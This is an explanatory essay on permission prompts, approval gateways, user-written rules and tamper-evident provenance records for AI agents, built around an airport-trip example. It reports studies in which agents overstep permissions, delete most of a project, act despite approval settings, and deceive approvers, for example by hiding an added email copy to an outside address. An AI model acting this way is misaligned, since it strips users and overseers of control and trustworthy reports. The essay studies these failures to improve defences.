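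Refusals raise the same problem. One interviewee denied several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "Deny" might have meant "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a single button can't show which the user meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users choose between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A traveller who denies a $95 car could then say whether the agent should still propose a $90 one.

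Matching the user's intent can't replace permission, because permissions should sometimes stop an agent from doing what the user wants. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a customer service agent, which must not act on one customer's account just because another customer wants it to.

### Approving the exact effect

An approval prompt protects the user only if it describes the action correctly and the software then runs that same action. "Allow the assistant to book your ride?" is too vague to ensure either. A useful prompt would state the pickup time (6:50), the destination, the price ($48) and the card to be charged.

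Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this with European payment rules, which require a payer's confirmation code to be tied to the amount and the payee. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. Many tools for building agents don't meet both conditions. They could measure the second condition in eight approval mechanisms, and four of those let someone change the action after approval.

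Their own design puts a gateway, a separate program on another machine, between the agent and its tools. The agent sends the gateway a proposed call. The gateway stores the call and writes an approval prompt for the user from the call's contents, with the agent's explanation marked as untrusted. The user approves on their phone, which signs a code computed from those contents. The gateway then runs the stored call once, and refuses if the agent submits a different price or card.

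Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description of its action, and 98% when they saw the gateway's prompt. In one attack, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. The agent's description left out the copy, and all 15 models approved the email. All 15 refused it when they saw the gateway's prompt. With that prompt, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because it displayed the placeholder text that the researchers had used for the message bodies.

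Binding stopped every attempt to swap the action after approval or reuse an approval. Both attacks always worked when the approval named only the session. The wording of the gateway's prompt also made a large difference, but only for approvers who used it. In another set of tests with a lying agent, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a simulated approver who checked the agent's own description, and 3% of the time against one who checked the gateway's prompt. For an approver who believed the agent's explanation, the rate stayed at 54% until the researchers removed the explanation from the screen.

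Kodathala and colleagues simulated the human approvers and assumed the rates at which they miss things, so the 3% shouldn't be read as a forecast for real users. The result about binding is firmer because it depends on what the software will run, not on anyone's attention. But an agent that kept sending requests still got one through in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on how often it could ask.

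### What researchers propose and what products offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents. They sort the proposals by how they handle three steps. First, the user specifies a limit, for example by choosing from a menu, writing a sentence or writing code. Second, the system derives an internal rule from what the user specified. Third, it enforces that rule. If a user types "no rides over $60", a model might derive a limit of $60 per ride or $60 in total. If it derives the wrong one, even perfect enforcement won't give the user the limit they meant. Some of the surveyed systems skip the first step and predict the rule from the user's request.

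Twelve of the proposals try to reduce the user's effort, eleven give their rules a precise formal basis, and twelve enforce their rules predictably, without relying on a model's judgement. No proposal does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

The commercial agents did better on later changes, but tended to offer either constant prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings and used Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder whenever a user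 reopened an old session, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access inside the app.

Automatically approving an unsent draft was arguably sensible, because a draft is easy to delete, but it contradicted the label users saw. Michael and Roesner tested the products in late May and early June 2026 and couldn't inspect their code. Some of these details have probably changed, particularly since automatic review became a default.

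### Fewer decisions, grouped by consequence

One objection to permissions this detailed is that nobody will use them. A person who wants a ride to the airport won't fill in six fields for each of an assistant's tools, and formal rule languages are too hard for most people. Even practitioners have conflicting wishes. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% wanted finer controls, but some interviewees approved requests by default because reading them took too long.

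Grouping actions by their possible consequences is better than adding finer controls for every tool. Anthropic's auto mode has more than 20 default blocking rules, which fall into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. For the airport assistant, the product might let it read mail and archive newsletters freely, set one spending limit for the whole trip, and ask before it cancels anything or writes to a stranger. The trip limit would also catch the second $48 car, which the rule for single rides allowed.

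Grouping makes each decision count for more. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, users approving an action could tick a box to allow similar ones. For the careless simulated approver, that option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because a single approval also covered later actions. Asking users to write the groups' rules may also weaken protection. In an experiment by Yan that *Let the Agent Do It?* cites, such rules blocked less overreach than either user approval of each action or review by a model.

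Careful defaults set by the product's designers therefore look more promising than a blank form. The designers would still have to decide which group each action belongs to, and an action's group can change while the agent works. Cancelling the airport car may cost nothing at 6:00 and $10 at 6:45, once the driver is on the way.

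## How ordinary people use permission prompts and standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared standing rules with permission prompts among people from outside the software industry. Those who wrote their own rules let through more actions that nobody had asked for than those who answered a prompt every time. With the airport assistant, a user could write four such rules in plain words, one each for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. The user would set them once, and the assistant would stop asking about every booking.

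### One scripted day under three designs

Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026 and had 113 left after exclusions. They supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and evening errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned tasks required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

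Each participant worked under one of three designs:

- **Approve everything:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a language model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight run and left ten for the 44 participants to decide, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Own rules:** 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of the four categories above. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

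The prompts described each action in the same plain words under all three designs, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Blocking every action would prevent all overreach but also stop the useful work, so the share of required actions that got through matters too. Participants who had to approve every action let through 94.1% of the required ones, and those with model review let through 96.9%. Completion also stayed high among participants who set their own rules.

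After statistical adjustment, rules that people wrote themselves blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than review by a model (3.2 to 25.8). They reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took time, and the net saving of about 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow when agents take more actions a day, because people write the rules only once.

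### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 people wrote 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the assistant tries to act. In the own-rules group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 triggered prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

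| Overreach action | Approved when prompted: approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
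| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last row shows what happened in the evening, when the assistant tried to read the user's private messages, which no task required. Ten of the 35 people had set private information to "never", so the software blocked the attempt. Two had set it to "allow", and the assistant read the messages without asking. The other 23 got a prompt, and 17 of them approved. In all, 19 of the 35 (54%) had their messages read, compared with 12 of 34 (35%) among people who approved everything and 19 of 44 (43%) with model review.

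The 74% in the table exaggerates the difference because the ten most cautious people never saw the prompt. Counting everyone narrows the gap but does not close it. The same is true of the other rows. Even if everyone who had not chosen "ask" had blocked the action, each of the seven actions would have gone ahead at least as often under the own-rules design as under either of the others.

### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

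Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Before the simulated day, participants said what the assistant should do in two example cases for each category. For deletion, one example was obvious junk found during a tidy-up the user had requested, and the other was an old record the user hadn't asked the assistant to touch. In 66 of the 140 pairs, people gave different answers to the two examples, and in 53 of those they chose an "ask" rule. A single rule for deletion can't allow the assistant to delete the junk but forbid it to delete the record. "Never" rules had a drawback too, because they blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

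But in 22 pairs the participant answered "allow" twice or "never" twice. They had a clear preference and only had to write it down as a rule, yet they did so in 11 of the 22 pairs and chose "ask" in 10. Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. A rule also covers cases beyond those the person can picture when stating a preference, and choosing "ask" lets them avoid deciding those cases in advance.

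Participants saw 56 prompts for overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, since $12 of travel insurance sounds more acceptable than "an optional add-on", but the experiment can't show why they approved. Their earlier answers did not block these actions because they had not turned them into rules.

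Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. Asking users how in control they felt would therefore not have revealed the weaker protection.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The participants had nothing to lose, because the money, the messages and the timesheet were all imaginary. People may well be less careful with an imaginary bank account than with their own. This probably raised approvals under all three designs, so it is a better reason to doubt the percentages than to doubt the difference between the designs.

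The script also defined which actions counted as overreach. Most participants approved the call to the airport, and many real users would consider it good service. Someone who approves the insurance has, in one sense, authorised it. The blocking rate is therefore a better measure of how closely people held the assistant to the assigned task than of how much harm they let through.

The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, although Yan registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance. Another weakness is that, after randomly assigning people to the three designs, Yan recruited more people for the own-rules design alone. Leaving out these later recruits reduces that group to 16 but widens the gaps (to 25.0 points from approving everything and 19.0 from model review), so the later recruits did not create them. The difference from approving everything also remains significant after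 correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.009), but the difference from model review does not (p = 0.068) and is only suggestive.

The set-up favoured some designs over others in two ways. The reviewing model passed every overreach action to the participants, whereas Anthropic's classifier let some real overreach through. Own rules also benefited because Yan had put every action in the right category beforehand. A real product would need software to work out that a tool with a technical name can delete files. Yan built such a sorter with a language model and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The sorter missed 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped.

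The experiment is good enough to reject the idea that simply writing their own rules protects people. It is too small and artificial to rank the three designs. The designs also differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature made people more willing to approve.

### Approval fatigue, informed trust and haste

People may approve a prompt without checking it because of fatigue, informed trust or haste, which all look the same from outside. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which a person who has answered many prompts keeps clicking "allow" but stops checking what they describe. But a user who has watched an assistant file forty newsletters correctly may reasonably trust it to file the next one and approve without reading, and someone with a car waiting may click "allow" because reading would take too long. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*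 named trust, time and fatigue as reasons for monitoring an agent more or less closely.

Fatigue, haste and informed trust predict different behavior. Fatigue should get worse as prompts accumulate, even without a deadline. Haste can impair judgment on the first prompt, but its effect should disappear when the deadline is removed. A person relying on informed trust should slow down when a request is unusual, which is when a tired or hurried person is most likely to miss something.

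None of the three fits Yan's participants well. They answered at most 18 prompts and had no history with the assistant. They had no deadline, though a flat fee of $10 gave them some reason to finish quickly. People who were asked to approve every action took about eight seconds per prompt, and those with their own rules took about nine. Among the people asked about every action, 88% allowed the airport call and only 21% allowed the public post. They seem to have read the prompts and judged whether the action was helpful or harmful, without checking whether they had asked for it.

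The best evidence of fatigue comes from Anthropic's test with paid coding testers, who blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. The drop is what fatigue would produce, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before it had much time to build. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results to support replacing prompts with automatic review.

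The same company reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most of the commands are routine, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, so such figures are weak evidence of fatigue, though people often cite them as proof of it. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which is more telling. They evidently can object when a screen gives them something to judge, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

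### What developers do about the prompts

Developers grant much broader permissions than Yan's participants did. Only 7% of the rules in Yan's experiment allowed a whole category. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Experienced users let agents run with full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its models, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The pattern looks more like informed trust than fatigue, because people stop checking each step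 and intervene when something seems wrong, which works only if they can recognize when something is wrong.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Reading the code would not catch every harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

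Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warning ordinary users about agents would make them read prompts more carefully.

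In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing file access, mostly from public bug trackers. Nearly all the agents were coding tools. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and checked its work. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the cases. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these and got a prompt that did not reveal what the action would do in 31, with some cases involving both.

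In a typical uninformative prompt, the agent asks to run a script and gives only the script's name. Approving the request authorises whatever the script contains, even though the request looks routine. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that record whether people got their data back, 40% describe a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

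Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to people facing hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but readers can rarely tell from a fault report whether its author was tired, trusting or in a hurry. They also can't calculate a rate from the collection, because the many people who approved everything without harm had nothing to report. Users were not the most frequent cause. The software that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218 cases and the model to 168.

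Ordinary users may also come to favor "allow" rules. Developers mostly write "allow" rules after seeing the same command repeatedly, whereas Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen the assistant do anything. After a month of approving invitations from the same three senders, many of those participants would probably choose "allow" too. No experiment covered here followed ordinary users long enough to test this.

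### What people object to afterwards

Although people approve requests readily, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that they mind a good deal about not being asked. In the study, twenty computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday jobs. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing it to the student first.

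All 20 called the missing confirmation the riskiest part of that job, although most rated the email itself adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without their approval.

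The students wanted the agent to ask first mainly when it was sending the email. On a five-point scale, that wish averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four jobs. The job with the highest stakes, checking that the right version of a graded assignment was ready to submit, scored lowest. In that job the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting. The researchers conclude that people want to be asked when an action reaches someone else and can't be undone. But the email and assignment jobs also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the cause. All the students did the jobs in the same order, and the email went to a test account. Eight students also disliked finding that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, even though they could delete the file in a second.

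Afterwards, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Yan's participants also wanted to be asked, so they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions described in the prompts. Strong demand for prompts is therefore poor evidence that prompts will stop unwanted actions. The students may have wanted prompts for another reason, such as the chance to add a sentence to the email before it was sent, which an "allow or deny" button doesn't offer.

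### Would better wording or fewer prompts fix this?

Designers of phone permissions and browser warnings faced much the same problem before agents existed. The research Yan reviews, including a 2012 study of Android phones by Felt and colleagues, finds that people overlook or misunderstand permission requests. It also finds that a security warning helps non-experts decide only if it fits what they already believe about the danger. Wu and colleagues add that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

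A phone permission covers one app and one kind of access, such as a map app's access to the user's location, and a user's earlier decision usually still suits them. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, across mail, bank and calendar, so "delete" may be right for one message and wrong for the next. Deciding once per app therefore works tolerably on phones but badly with agents. But an agent's prompt can be far more specific than a phone's, and "Add $12 travel insurance" is easier to judge than "allow access to payments".

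Better wording helps when the prompt hides the effect, as it did in the 31 file reports. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, language models acting as approvers caught far more attacks once the prompt stated what would happen. But Yan's prompts were already clear. Of the 23 people with their own rules who saw "Read your private messages," 17 said yes, and simpler wording would not have told them anything new.

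Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful on a day with only 18 actions, which weakens the case for cutting prompts. With model review, people saw ten prompts where others saw 18. Seven of the ten described overreach, and the instructions said that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. These are nearly ideal conditions for saying no, but participants still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than people who were asked about all 18 actions. Cutting prompts would still save time, and it may matter more in long sessions like those of the coding testers, where attention seemed to fall.

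Yan proposes that the screen for setting rules show people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them for approval, so that they know they are postponing a decision. After several approvals for the same recipient, the software could also suggest a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to that person while still asking about new ones. Narrow rules should be easier to commit to, because the user has already seen the cases they cover. Nobody has yet tested whether narrow rules block more overreach.

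Telling users whether an action belongs to the assigned task might also help. Yan's participants knew what each action was, but the prompts did not include this information. A line such as "Nothing in your request called for this" could appear above the question about private messages. The software would have to work out when to show it, probably with a model, and reviewing models have done worst at deciding what a vague request covers. If the software wrongly left the line out, people might take its absence as a reason to approve.

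## Provenance: records of who asked for, allowed and did what

Users approve an action before it happens, but they may also need to find out afterwards what led to it. Suppose the airport assistant moves the pickup from 6:50 to 5:15. The airline may have brought the flight forward, the user may have asked for more time at the airport, or a stranger may have planted an instruction in an email. Only the last case is a reason to cut off the assistant's access to email, but the new booking looks the same in all three. Provenance, the record linking each action to the request, authority, information and agent behind it, would let the user tell the cases apart.

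### What provenance adds to a log

A raw log lists events in order. It might show that the assistant opened an email at 20:14 and ordered a car at 20:15, but not that the assistant took the pickup time from the email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary traces record what each step did but not what it relied on, so the reader has to infer the connection.

Performance monitoring, which engineers call observability, mainly serves the people who run a system. A dashboard can show that a booking tool responded in 300 milliseconds but not who asked for the booking.

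An explanation is an account of why something happened, such as "I moved your pickup because of roadworks," and the agent usually writes it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that the system that acted may also generate the account that justifies the action. A provenance record lets the user check that account. If the record shows that the assistant never looked up the traffic, the explanation is probably false. The record can show what information the model had when it chose 5:15 over 5:30, but not why it made that choice.

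### The PROV vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general vocabulary called PROV for such records. Its data model, *Prov-dm*, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or trustworthiness. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains the three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is whoever is responsible for an activity. PROV's "agent" therefore includes the user as well as the software.

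An invented record of the airport booking, made on Thursday evening, could look like this:

| Time | Activity | Agent | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | ask for the trip | user | | request: "get me to the airport tomorrow" |
| 20:14:40 | look up the flight | assistant | request, airline email | departure time: Friday 9:40 |
| 20:15:10 | propose a car | assistant | request, departure time | proposal: Friday 6:50, $48, personal card |
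| 20:15:12 | approve | user | proposal | approval of that proposal only |
| 20:15:13 | order the car | booking agent, for the assistant | proposal, approval | booking |
| 20:15:15 | charge the card | payment program, for the booking agent | booking, approval | receipt for $48 |

A reader can start from the receipt and follow the "used" column back through the booking and the approval to the airline's email and the user's own words.

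PROV is older than today's AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* argues that earlier extensions of PROV lack concepts these agents need, and it adds records of an agent's prompts and decisions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that much of PROV carries over. "Use", "generate" and "derive" keep their meanings, while relations such as "trigger" and "invalidate" need stronger meanings. "Support" and "contradict" are new, because they depend on the content of the evidence. For example, if a second email gives the departure as 8:55, a person or model has to read both emails to notice the conflict. The person or model can be wrong, so a record with these relations contains judgements as well as logged events.

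A record can follow the PROV format and still be false. The documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, describes a PROV record as someone's account of what happened, and two people can make conflicting records that are both valid. For example, the ride company's record might show that the user asked for 5:15.

### Making the record hard to fake

An assistant that writes its own record could leave out the stranger's email, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in the email. The remedy is to put the recorder between the agent and its tools. Kodathala and colleagues do this with their approval gateway, and Nian and colleagues describe a similar program called Aegis. Aegis reads each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It saves the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.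 Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

Such a record is good evidence that a particular call went through the recorder. It doesn't cover anything the agent did by another route, such as a browser session the recorder can't monitor. Aegis records which program made the call more reliably than it records the whole chain of delegation behind it.

Someone could still edit the record later, and chained hashes make such edits visible. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Each entry's hash also takes in the hash of the entry before it:

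hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the proposed pickup from 6:50 to 5:50, that entry's hash no longer matches the one built into the approval entry. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later hash. A person who controls the whole log can do that, so someone else needs to keep a copy of a recent hash.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, builds a recorder for agents that run on people's own computers and arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. The owner of a log with 10,000 entries can prove that it contains a particular entry by sharing fourteen 32-byte hashes (448 bytes), without revealing the other entries. Zhang concedes that anyone with full administrator access could stop the recorder, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a home computer, that person is usually the user, so the log is weaker evidence in the user's own dispute with a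 ride company. Hashes also can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it.

Delegation credentials are digitally signed records of the authority a user gives an agent. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but others can check it. The user's phone might sign a statement that this assistant may spend up to $60 on one ride before 9:40 on Friday. The signature is strong evidence that the statement was signed with the user's key, but it can't show who was holding the phone. South and colleagues proposed such credentials in 2025. Nian and colleagues note that the proposal covers the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards.

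### Signed mandates for payments

Payment mandates connect an agent's authority to a particular purchase. The best-documented version is in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* (version 0.2), uses a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for how they pay. Each mandate can be open, with stated conditions, or closed, for one exact transaction.

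If the user wants the assistant to book a car while they sleep, the steps are roughly these:

1. The assistant drafts open mandates, such as one car to the airport between 6:30 and 7:00 on Friday, for up to $60 on the personal card.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model may control, shows the user these conditions and obtains a signature.
3. The assistant finds a car, and the ride company signs a checkout for 6:50 at $48.
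4. The assistant signs closed mandates with its own key. They contain a hash of that checkout.
5. The ride company checks the purchase against the user's conditions, the card provider checks the payment, and each side issues a receipt.

A car for 7:30 would fail the check. If the user is present, they see and sign the exact purchase instead.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together give strong evidence of what the user authorised and what the ride company accepted. AP2 describes them as evidence of what the user saw, which slightly overstates what they prove, since they show only what the screen was supposed to display. The protocol relies on that screen to get informed consent and cannot test whether the user gave it. If the assistant misreads the flight time and drafts conditions for Friday evening, every later check will pass once the user signs them.

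Version 0.2 also does not specify how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the evidence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says only that the evidence should help payment networks work out who is liable.

A single mandate is not enough for spending that builds up over time. If a user sets a monthly limit on rides, for instance, several companies need to know how much of it the user has already spent. EMVCo, which maintains specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for keeping such shared records. EMVCo accepted comments on the draft until 30 September 2026.

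### What an audit needs, and what existing systems keep

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach. The verdict names the action, its context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible and how well protected the evidence is. Each part requires something different from the record:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the airport record could fail |
|---|---|---|
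| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a booking but not the time or price |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt to book a $95 car, which the software blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the payment program but not the assistant that started the purchase |
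| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An employee could edit it unnoticed |

The policy row has the most practical consequence for designers. An auditor checking the rule "no charge without the user's approval" can find that the assistant followed it, that the assistant broke it, or that the record can't settle the question. If the record format has no place for approvals, the record can never settle it, however many events the system logs. Designers therefore have to decide which rules they will want to check, and only then what to record.

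Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier works, including safety tests, enforcement tools and audit frameworks, and found that none met all five conditions. Evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. Only two of the approaches protected records against unnoticed changes.

The researchers also used an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan didn't measure the projects' records directly, but the researchers treat its findings as indirect evidence of poor auditability, reasoning that an insecure system is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That connection is weaker than they suggest, since a separate recorder could accurately log a malicious input to an insecure tool.

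When logs are missing, investigators may still find evidence of which agent wrote a passage. One method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, its accuracy fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal can't establish whether the user approved an action such as a payment.

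All of this evidence comes from the team's own tools, and nobody has yet used them for a complete audit of one working system. The results show that trustworthy records are technically feasible, but not how many commercial assistants keep them.

### The case for recording more, and what it costs

An assistant might use one add-on to read flight times and another to book cars. If the first reports times in the destination's time zone and the second reads them as being in the user's, the car could arrive three hours late. Each add-on works as its maker intended, so each maker can blame the other. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue from cases like this that testing each part separately isn't enough. They want each party's contribution to be measured, traced through the whole run, and recorded while the agent works, so that someone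 can step in before the harm is irreversible.

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their own machines, much as they can already ask to see data held about them. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

Hu and colleagues call explicit provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility in practice, which seems too strong. If the company selling the assistant had to refund any wrong booking, a claim would require proof that the booking was wrong, but not a measure of how much each add-on contributed to the error. The company would then want provenance to decide which supplier should reimburse it.

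The most serious objection is privacy. Even the six-line airport record reveals when the user will be away from home, and a full record could include their mail, bank details and other people's messages. Nian and colleagues accept that thorough records can conflict with rules on collecting as little personal data as possible, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but don't establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. Every field a designer removes could make some rule impossible to check. Storing only a hash of the airline's email would partly solve this, because the user could later produce the email and show that it matches, while a stranger who obtained the record couldn't read the message.

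Recording a call takes only a few milliseconds, so a large volume of records mainly burdens the people who read them, as in Passi and Singh's geography test. Many records also make sense only to the developers who designed them.

Shi and DiFranzo propose showing different people different views of a single record. A user would see the actions that matter and what they can still change, and an auditor would see the permissions and the version of each rule. Someone affected by one action would see only that action, the authority claimed for it and whom to contact. Every view would carry the same identifier, to keep later accounts tied to the original event. This would reveal less information and give each person less to read, but whoever designs a short view can leave out the detail that a complaint depends on. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary people can find errors in such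 a view.

### An approval given in two seconds

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Shi and DiFranzo take this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens and argue that a log can serve as evidence in this process but doesn't provide anyone to judge the conduct or impose consequences. If the assistant upsets a friend by declining their call, the friend has nowhere to complain, even if the user's computer holds a perfect log.

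A review of 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, found that 37 clearly described records of the agent's actions. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action, and one a way for people to challenge an action. One person did most of the classifying, and the documents may omit controls that exist in the products, so the counts don't measure how common the controls are.

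A company with a good provenance record might still try to settle the matter with a short argument:

1. The user approved the action.
2. Approval shows that the user understood it.
3. Whoever understood an action should answer for it.

It would follow that the user should answer for the action. To test this, suppose the assistant misreads the 9:40 flight as an evening one. At 20:15:10 it displays "Car to airport, Friday 18:50, $48, personal card." The user approves it two seconds later. A separate recorder captured the prompt, the hashes match, and the user's phone signed the approval. No car comes on Friday morning, and the $48 is not refundable.

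The user did approve the action. The record ties the approval to this exact booking, as Kodathala and colleagues recommend.

The record doesn't show that the user understood the prompt. In two seconds, an adult who reads 240 words a minute can read this eight-word prompt but has no time left to compare it with the flight. The record would be the same whether the user read it quickly and missed the error or clicked out of habit. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) finds that existing provenance systems generally track model calls and agent actions but not the user's own assessment. A longer delay wouldn't prove that the user understood either, since Yan's participants took more time and still approved much of the overreach. Eye tracking might show that the user looked at "18:50", but not that they noticed the error, and it would make the record far more intrusive.

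The claim that whoever understood should answer is also doubtful, because people can be at fault for things they failed to understand. Hu and colleagues' formal account is useful here. They measure a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

Here the harm is a $48 charge for a useless car. Without the user's approval there would have been no charge, so the user's κ is 1 − 0 = 1. The company's κ is also 1, because there would have been no such charge if the assistant had read the time correctly. Each party who could reasonably have foreseen the harm is then responsible in proportion to their κ. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed person in that position should have anticipated, so failing to read the prompt isn't an excuse.

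On this account, the user and the company could each bear half. If the prompt had said only "Book your ride?", the user could not have foreseen the charge for an evening car, and their share would fall to zero. These numbers are less exact than they look, because nobody can observe κ directly and most of the disagreement would be over what counts as reasonable. But the account does show why the company can't rely on the approval alone. The company can see how quickly all its users approve prompts, and if most of them take two seconds, it should expect them to miss a wrong hour.

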